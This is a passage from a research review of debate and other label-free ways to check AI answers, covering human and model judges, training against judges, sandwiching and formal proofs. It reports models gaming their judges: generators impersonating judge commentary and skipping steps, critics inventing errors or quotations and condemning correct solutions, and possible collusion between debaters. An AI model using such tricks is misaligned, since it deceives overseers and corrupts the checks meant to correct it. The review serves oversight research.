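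The first condition may not be necessary either. Two equally accurate checkers can do better together if they make different mistakes, and a judge that tested every objection could benefit from a critic no better than itself. Here the debater and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared many errors. Testing a critic from another family would be useful.

### One criticism did as well as a full debate

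Accuracy didn't measurably change when the researchers gave the judge only the answer and the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with the short and full debates 94–99% of the time. A developer who only wants a verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals. On the code problems, adding a second consultant did not raise accuracy as much as adding a critic did, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

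Once the judge had seen a concrete objection, more argument rarely changed its decision. This supports independent criticism more than the game Irving and colleagues proposed, where the debaters take turns making statements up to a fixed limit.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 also ended up within three points of the critic's, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. A separate judge is meant to guard against a dishonest critic, but these critics could agree with the proposer and seldom invented faults. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can use a mostly sincere critic, but not that it could resist one trying to mislead it.

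A critic's objection also has to be relevant to whether the final answer is correct. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could point out real errors in the reasoning even though the answer was right.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues compared people and models on facts instead of code. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Some participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others had a consultant instead of a debate. Every condition included roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic.

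The study includes 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Model judges started with much higher accuracy, as the table shows.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
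| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Of these changes, only those for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

The human result is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The percentages correspond to 92 people giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 at the end. The group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. If everyone had simply guessed, they would have given 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The debate and consultancy groups also began ten points apart and finished nine points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

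Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, to see whether the correction carried over. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, but the plausible range was 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the benefit transfers.

Rahman and colleagues' study, with 448 sessions of each kind, provides stronger evidence that debate beats standard consultancy with human judges. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Mainstream judges were 71.1% accurate after debates and about 56% accurate after consultancies. The abstract reports this difference as a "15.2%" improvement, but debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and the rest of the difference is mostly because consultancy lowered it. For sceptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The published version of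 the paper reports leads of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

When consultants argued against people's initial answers, three-quarters of those who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, but half of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. The paper suggests that disagreement often triggered resistance, but these figures look more like a sign of too much trust. An opposing debater seems to help mainly by giving people who are already right a reason to keep their answer.

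### Biases that an opponent doesn't remove

People can also trust a model too much after doing their own research. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, looking things up made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look. A critic could point out the contradicting evidence they missed, but in an earlier pilot, 192 people who were shown a short argument for each option were 73% accurate, no better than the model alone at 75%.

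A judge also has to weigh the arguments by their substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. A model rewrote only one side's speeches to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to keep returning to an early point. Among 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

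The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the 8.6 points don't measure how much an average long or jargon-filled speech sways people. A model in training could search for persuasive wording in much the same way, so the result is still relevant to debate as a source of rewards. But the opponent couldn't respond to the new wording, and a live opponent might have pointed out a fallacy.

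Participants were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect differences in how hard the stories were.

People who correctly noticed which side was using the technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. More careful readers may both notice the technique and cite physical evidence, so neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would make judges more accurate.

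### Using several judges

Using several judges can cancel out individual mistakes if those mistakes differ. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human participants and counted votes. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debates and discussions, participants were right in 61.3% of all judgments and in 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

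Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This resembles the findings on multi-agent discussion, where most of the benefit came from voting.

In panels of model judges, the researchers instructed some members to hold a true belief and others a false one. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, neither voting nor larger panels significantly improved accuracy. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven that mixed different models and invented backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied both together, so it is unclear which helped.

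### Why people and models responded differently

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models don't. That describes changes in accuracy, and part of the contrast arises because the models started out more accurate, probably because the facts were in their training data. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people. On these questions, a model that hadn't read a debate would be a better judge than a person who had.

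To create model judges with false beliefs, the researchers told them which view of the topic to hold, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference for three other commercial models. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. Unlike a person with a mistaken belief, a judge therefore had to choose between playing its assigned role and following the evidence.

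Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the debater is moderately stronger than the judge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma too weak to follow them. But people gained from debate despite presumably being furthest behind the debaters, and GPT-5.2 gained despite being one of the strongest judges, so overall ability is probably too crude a measure to predict which judges benefit. Training may also matter, since models are trained to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments. For example, *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that larger models partly matched individual people's ratings of debate speeches but differed substantially from people in their overall pattern of judging.

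The studies also gave judges different things to check, as the table shows.

| Study | Judges | Evidence available to the judge | Who chose the debaters' sides | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations from a hidden story | Experimenters | Standard consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | People and models | Arguments that cite sources | Experimenters | Standard consultancy |
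| Elasky and colleagues | Models | The whole problem and answer | Critic chose whether to oppose | Open consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | The debaters' claims and the judge's own knowledge | Experimenters | Standard consultancy |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Story facts selected by the debaters | Experimenters | Debate without the added techniques |

Capable model judges gained from debate on code and puzzles, where they could test an objection, but mostly didn't on factual questions, where they couldn't. If a debater says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can trace the program to check. But when debaters give conflicting accounts of an unfamiliar technology, the judge can only decide which sounds more plausible, unless one account contradicts something the judge already knows. Differences in the task could therefore explain much of the apparent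 difference between human and model judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave both kinds of judge the same COVID-19 claims, people were right 70.1% of the time after debates and ordinary model judges 69.8%. Models instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5%.

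## What happens when a model is trained against its checker

The debaters in those experiments were not trained on their judges' verdicts, so they had no chance to learn what would fool a particular judge. When a model is trained against a checker, it gets a verdict on every answer, and the kinds of answers the checker approves become more common. The third premise is that the checker still works during this training.

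### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Training makes the wrong answers that a checker accepts more common, so its false positive rate can rise even though the checker itself hasn't changed. If $p$ is the generator's accuracy, $t$ the checker's true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate, the average reward is

$$\bar{r} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

The model's reward rises when its answers improve, but also when the checker accepts a larger share of its wrong answers. In the invented figures below, the checker accepts 90% of correct answers throughout.

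| Stage of training | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Average reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 20 | 62 |
| Peak | 73 | 40 | 77 |
| Later | 65 | 85 | 88 |

A developer without labels sees only the last column, so has no reason to stop training at the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), an early study of optimising too hard against a learned reward. Majority-vote rewards, which use no separate checker, can collapse in a similar way.

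### Adding a critic to the training

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of whether a critic can prevent this. Kenton and colleagues trained a generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

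In the baseline, the judge read the generator's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short critique, which the judge read before voting. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was one minus that fraction, so six favourable votes out of eight gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both generator and critic, with different prompts, and about half of each batch trained it in each role. In either role, it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. A third run used labels instead of a judge (RLVR).

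To measure reward hacking, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the hidden labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In the symbols used above, where $\bar{r}$ is also the share of answers that the judge accepts, the coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\bar{r}\,(1-\bar{r})}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the invented example, it falls from 0.71 at the start to 0.52 at the peak and 0.07 later, while the reward keeps rising. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

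In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on true labels gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

The 45% is a rough estimate, based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with labels. The critic would have recovered 66% of the gap if the labelled run's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, and 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its own interval. The analysis also treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes their figures look more certain than they are.

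The difference in accuracy after the peaks matters more than the two-point gap between the peaks themselves. A developer without labels would end up with whatever accuracy the model had when training stopped, and after a long run debate would lead by more than two points. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

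The reward could also stay steady while the generator and critic keep finding new tricks to use against each other. To check for this, the researchers matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the generator after about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training with labels.

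### What the generator learned to exploit

Without a critic, the generator learned several ways to win votes for wrong answers. It used an authoritative tone, skipped steps, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted commentary made to look like it came from the judge or a critic. This fake commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark.

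The judge's checking also got worse, although its weights were frozen. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the generator's steps and accepted unjustified claims. The generator had learned to write text that made the judge check less. Testing the judge on ordinary solutions before training would not have revealed this weakness.

These tricks carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with labels did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap in reward was far smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They attribute this to the judge tending to have the same blind spots on every problem, while much of mathematical skill is specific to the problem. A model could therefore learn to exploit its judge everywhere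 from a small number of exploitable questions. Wilson and colleagues found that errors that share a direction, as these do, are far more damaging than unrelated errors.

With a critic, the generator didn't develop the impersonation or the other overt tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues can't say exactly how the critic prevented the overt tricks. A trick may stop working once an opponent can point it out to the judge. The critic could also help by drawing the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

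### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve problems on its own and had to rely on what the debaters wrote.

The generator exploited the weakened judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator rebut the critique helped further. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the standard judge with only a critique. A rebuttal had not helped the standard judge in preliminary runs, so the extra round seems to help only when the judge is weak.

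The quality of the debates was less encouraging than the accuracy results. Against the weakened judge, the critic's arguments often contained invented quotations or false claims that the generator had misread the question, and the generator's rebuttals became accusatory. Even so, when the judge saw the full exchange, it paid more attention to mathematical detail and its verdicts were more reliable.

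When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak in each version of the training, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them, but the generator's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a mild test, since a prompt is easier to train away than a habit the model has learned.

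### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic also learns from the judge's verdicts, and it has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

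A judge that rejects everything gives the generator nothing to learn from, which would explain a stall but not a collapse. Because one model played both roles, training it to write long attacks may also have damaged its problem-solving. Kenton and colleagues mention interference between the roles as a risk but didn't test for it.

To restore the balance, they asked the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Training was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But some errors are hard to explain in 150 words, so a limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge can also prevent valid objections. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, current models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge by default.

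Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming them earned no reward. It pointed out steps that the generator had in fact skipped, but it also raised minor objections about ambiguous wording in the problem. It behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution.

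Rewarding the critic for honesty was difficult. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using labels. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so. A critic rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it seldom changed its verdict. This difficulty in convincing the judge limits how much even an honest critic can help.

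### Simpler defences that didn't work

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce reward hacking without a critic. They first showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The generator exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline judge, because comparing solutions trained it more efficiently to satisfy the judge's preferences, which also depended on things other than correctness.

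They then had the generator write its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than in the baseline. The researchers suspect that formatting took effort the model would otherwise have put into the mathematics. Neither result rules out the general idea, since each experiment tested only one version of it and the first was preliminary.

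Debate didn't always help either. Preliminary versions that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

An experiment published around the same time seems to contradict the claim that debate protects the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as generator and critic on the harder problems in MATH. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and another copy of the Qwen model in the other. The experiment compared training on labels, training on the judge's verdict without a critic, and two forms of debate. In the shorter form, the judge read a solution and a critique, and in the longer form it also read a rebuttal and the critic's final reply.

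With the Llama judge, the generator's final accuracy under debate was between its accuracy with labels and its accuracy without a critic. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, as expected, since that judge was nearly always right at the start.

In the longer form of debate, however, the Llama judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final reply, when the generator could no longer respond. The stronger judge's verdicts got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

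A generator can keep improving while its judge gets worse. Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors suggests that improvement depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 50% of the wrong ones, making it right 82% of the time. If a harsh critic lowers both acceptance rates by 40 points, the judge is right only 58% of the time. But correct solutions are still 40 points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so the generator still gets more reward on average for correct solutions, until the judge rejects nearly everything.

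The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak. The plots show a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Accuracy also rose in every run, including those without a critic, so debate had no collapse to prevent. The decline in the judge's verdicts is more convincing, because it happened with both judges and the researchers could see its cause in the transcripts.

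### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions to them correctly, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own problems left room for the generator and the critic to improve. This explanation makes sense for the critic. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most one time in 20, so nearly all its further reward has to come from unfair attacks. At 75% accuracy, it could win up to a quarter of the time by attacking only real errors.

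But their preliminary runs suggest that the problems aren't the whole explanation. On the harder problems, the critic took over just as thoroughly until they limited its length. In the Qwen experiment, a response could be up to 768 tokens long, or more than 500 words, while DeepMind's critics could write at most 150 words. The word limit may therefore explain much of the difference. Testing both sets of problems with the same limit could separate the two explanations.

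Wells and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the rules of the game. Their critic always spoke last, and it always received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. They expect other models to behave the same way on other tasks. They suggest two possible repairs, which are penalising the critic heavily when the generator can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They haven't shown that either would work, and they worry that each might only lead to a subtler exploit.

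The DeepMind critic had the same one-sided reward and also spoke last in the main experiment, so its better behaviour is not evidence that the rules are sound. A length limit reduced the damage but did not remove the incentive.

### Whether the critic needs training

Debate takes more compute when the critic is trained too, so it helps to know whether that is necessary. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied this without training any model. They drew 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every resulting debate. They could then calculate which solution a generator would submit if it picked the best of $n$, and how that would change if the critic also picked its most damaging critique out of $m$.

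Picking the best of $n$ shifts probability towards the answers that score highest. If an answer ranks $k$-th from the bottom in a pool of $N$, the probability of ending up with it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50, the judge's top answer has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. Increasing $n$ therefore simulates stronger training on the judge's verdicts.

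On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, picking the solutions the judge scored highest made accuracy fall as the scores rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this. On ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, picking by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal helped further on both tasks but lowered accuracy on mathematical proofs in Lean. Giving the generator a correspondingly larger thinking budget helped less on code and puzzles, so the gains there weren't just due to the extra text.

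Optimising the critic by having it pick its best attack out of ten made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. Gould and colleagues don't consider the question settled, because their main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to distinguish small effects from noise. A much larger sample would have been expensive, at roughly $500 per problem with rebuttals.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a frozen critic was no better than none. Both findings could be right. Best-of-$n$ selection chooses, separately for each problem, among answers the original model already writes. Reinforcement learning can gradually build up a habit that was rare or absent in the original model and apply it to every problem. A frozen critic may therefore be enough for best-of-$n$ selection but fail under reinforcement learning, where the generator has time to learn what the critic overlooks.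 But DeepMind published few details of those runs, and the critics may have differed in other ways. Nobody has yet reported a comparison of frozen and learning critics over full training runs with everything else equal.

An older result gives some support to training debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue about stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, and its reward was the judge's final confidence in that answer. After this training, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

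The experiment measured whether the judge picked the right side, not whether the model's own answers improved. Debaters were assigned their answers, so they couldn't learn to give better ones. Much of debate's benefit came from letting the judge compare two cases. When the judge read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's, most of debate's lead over a single consultant disappeared. But the judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, and it didn't rise as the two consultants did. That difference may be more important, because training increases persuasiveness.

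### What the training protects

Debate training has protected the generator's accuracy on competition maths more clearly than anything else. Developers who want only that accuracy can tolerate a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the generator's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate, so it doesn't matter to them if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead to better solutions.

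A company might want to keep using the debate after training, for instance by relying on the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to show customers. If the critic has learned to call every answer wrong, as in the Qwen experiment, that filter would throw away many correct answers. Training could thus improve the generator while making the debate a worse check on its answers.

These experiments also don't show that the solutions are sound, because both teams scored only final answers. A model could reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still count as a success. The judge in the DeepMind experiment also had to rule on the final answer, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might have to solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer was right. That removes much of the advantage of checking an answer over producing one.

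Debate also depends on the two sides competing. If a model already tends to deceive the judge, two copies of it could cooperate, with the critic withholding its objections. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to prevent such collusion if it starts from models that don't yet collude, because a critic that stays silent about an error loses reward. They haven't tested debate training on models that tend to collude from the start.

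Even when a critic tries its best, the judge's weaknesses remain a problem. According to theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, though a varied jury might reduce the risk. The debate protocols with the strongest theoretical guarantees don't yet offer practical protection, since Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to play one of them.

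In mathematics, a critic can often point to a specific wrong step that the judge can check. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge of open-ended research or questions of value to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. They haven't yet trained models with debate on such tasks.

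## Testing a checker where no labels exist

Almost all the evidence about label-free checks comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can hide the labels and score the check afterwards. Developers want to use the checks on research findings, long documents and matters of judgment. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers to competition problems might accept 5% of the false claims in a literature review, or 60%, and testing it on more competition problems won't show which.

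Some of these questions have no agreed answer. For example, researchers can measure how often a judge agrees with people about whether a policy is fair, but not how often it is right. Tests outside the usual benchmarks therefore mostly use questions whose labels are expensive or only become available later.

### Experts who score the answers afterwards

Ajeya Cotra proposed a method in 2021 that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. It works as follows:

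1. Non-experts use the model and the check to decide which answers to accept, with no help from experts.
2. Experts score the accepted answers and a sample of the rejected ones.
3. Researchers calculate how often the non-experts were right.

If experts review 200 answers that the checker accepted and find 170 correct, its precision is 85%. They also review a sample of rejected answers to see how many correct ones the checker rejected. This method, called sandwiching, needs experts but no answer key, so researchers can use it on a legal memo or a medical summary.

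In a sandwiching experiment, where experts grade non-experts' answers, the non-experts can score well by copying a good model. Recchia and colleagues suspected that participants in a 2022 experiment did this. Accuracy on the questions the model got wrong is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. The experts can also miss errors, particularly if the model has learned to write persuasively, and once a model is better than every available expert, no one is qualified to grade the answers.

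Experts can also set research questions that they have already solved. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose authors had already found solutions. Even with those solutions, correctness is hard to establish without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). A correct new proof may be completely different from the problem author's own.

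### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can label easy problems, train a verifier on them and use it on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained verifiers on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark, and these verifiers helped to select and reward solutions at the harder levels.

This is good evidence of transfer within one subject and over a modest step in difficulty, but it doesn't show how far the transfer goes. Even the better verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study levelled off at about 65% accuracy on hard mathematics problems. A developer could train a verifier on the easiest level and measure how quickly accuracy falls at each harder labelled level, but any estimate beyond the hardest of these would still be a guess.

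Changing the task can cause more problems than making it harder. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained three Qwen vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers to a question, and a frozen Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. Lin then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

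This worked on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, for the one pairing of model and verifier Lin tested. Lin tested six pairings on MMMU, which covers 30 college subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training signal | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier's scores | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| MMMU, verifier's scores | 3.5 | −1.4 |
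| MMMU, correct answers preferred using labels | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| MMMU, only answers the verifier scored highly | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Four of the six models became worse on new questions, even though scores had risen on the MMMU training questions and the verifier had succeeded on MathVista. A developer who saw only those two earlier results would have had good reason to continue.

The third row shows that the verifier was only part of the problem, since labels hardly helped on new questions either. Lin separates the two causes by comparing directions of change in the model's parameters. Let $g_V$ be the update that the verifier's scores produce, $g_P$ the update that correct preferences would produce on the training questions, and $g_Q$ the same for new questions. Then

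$$F = \cos(g_V, g_P), \qquad T = \cos(g_P, g_Q)$$

$F$ is low if the verifier misdirects training, and $T$ is low if even correct training doesn't carry over to new questions. By this measure, a small update in the verifier's direction is guaranteed to help on new questions if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. The sum was 79 degrees on MathVista. For one MMMU pairing it was 140 degrees, so improvement was not guaranteed, and the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the useful direction.

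The drop of 1.4 points is not well established. It amounts to about three questions in a test set of 200, most of the runs used a single random seed, and one pairing accounts for more than half of the average loss. The contrast between the two columns is more convincing, because training only on answers the verifier scored highly did better on new questions in all six pairings. But calculating $F$ and $T$ requires labels for both sets of questions, so a developer without labels can't use $F$ and $T$ to find out whether a verifier is safe to train on.

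### Planted errors and later outcomes

A tester can insert errors into a document and count how many the checker finds. This suits long documents because the tester only needs to know about the inserted errors, not whether the rest is correct.

Suppose a checker finds 45 of 50 planted errors in a report, along with 18 that were already there. If it finds 90% of both kinds, the report had 20 original errors and the checker missed two. If the original errors are harder to spot and it finds only 30% of them, the report had 60 and the checker missed 42. The second case is quite likely when the report comes from a strong model, or from one trained against the checker.

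Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which a model removed a planted error while translating a proof for checking. They wrote an incorrect proof of a true statement, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, when the correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, but the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Lean's acceptance gave no sign that the written proof was wrong.

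Another option is to record a checker's verdicts now and label them later, once the outcomes are known. This ensures that the checker didn't see the answers in training. Forecasts are the obvious case. A single outcome reveals little about a forecast, though, because an event correctly given an 80% chance still doesn't happen one time in five.

Research claims can take much longer to settle. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but a formal verification came only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Any checker from 2013 would have been obsolete by then. Waiting also favours claims that somebody cares enough to test. When the company Axiom Math formalised a large theorem about finite groups, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. These had apparently survived for years because nobody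 had checked those pages so closely.

### What agreement between checkers can reveal

When several checkers judge the same unlabelled answers, the pattern of their agreement gives some information about their accuracy. If two checkers disagree on 20% of answers, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. This lower limit needs no assumptions, but agreement sets no similar upper limit, because both checkers can be wrong about the same answer.

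To get an estimate, a developer has to assume something about how the verifiers' errors are correlated. Weaver assumes they are independent once the correct answer is known. In the earlier example with three verifiers, A's false positive rate was estimated at 20%. Suppose A and B share some mistakes, which makes them accept the same answer five percentage points more often. The same equations now give an estimate of 11% for A. They also make B look better than it is and C, which shares no mistakes with either, look worse.

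Three verifiers give three equations, one for each pair, and three unknowns, so an estimate can fit the data perfectly and still be false. Four verifiers give six equations and only four unknowns. Those equations may contradict one another, which would reveal that the assumption of independent errors is wrong. But the equations can still be consistent if all four verifiers share the same errors. Shared errors are the main concern because models from different companies do make similar mistakes, and adding more of these models is unlikely to help.

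### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof avoids estimates, but the proof checker confirms only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the original question. JURY-RL accepted some wrong answers because of faulty translations into formal statements.

Experts make these errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean translations of 50 published theorems, which experts wrote by hand and reviewed. Audits by two AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written, mostly because it left out a trivial assumption. The experts fixed the problems and no more have surfaced since, but it is unknown how many the audits missed.

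*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a collection of Lean files can also compile when its main theorem depends on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or is weaker than the claim in the paper being formalized. In the system it describes, LeanTrail, a program determines what has been proved, and a language model judges whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The model may misjudge the match, but its error can't cause an unproved result to be marked as proved.

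This division leaves much less for a person to judge. They compare the statements and definitions, which are usually a small fraction of the code, and leave the proof to the program, so checking is easier than answering here.

In November 2026, a committee of five physicists relied on this to assess OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They also used OpenAI's Astra to help them digest the code (Head Topics, *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result*), so their check was not fully independent of the company's models.

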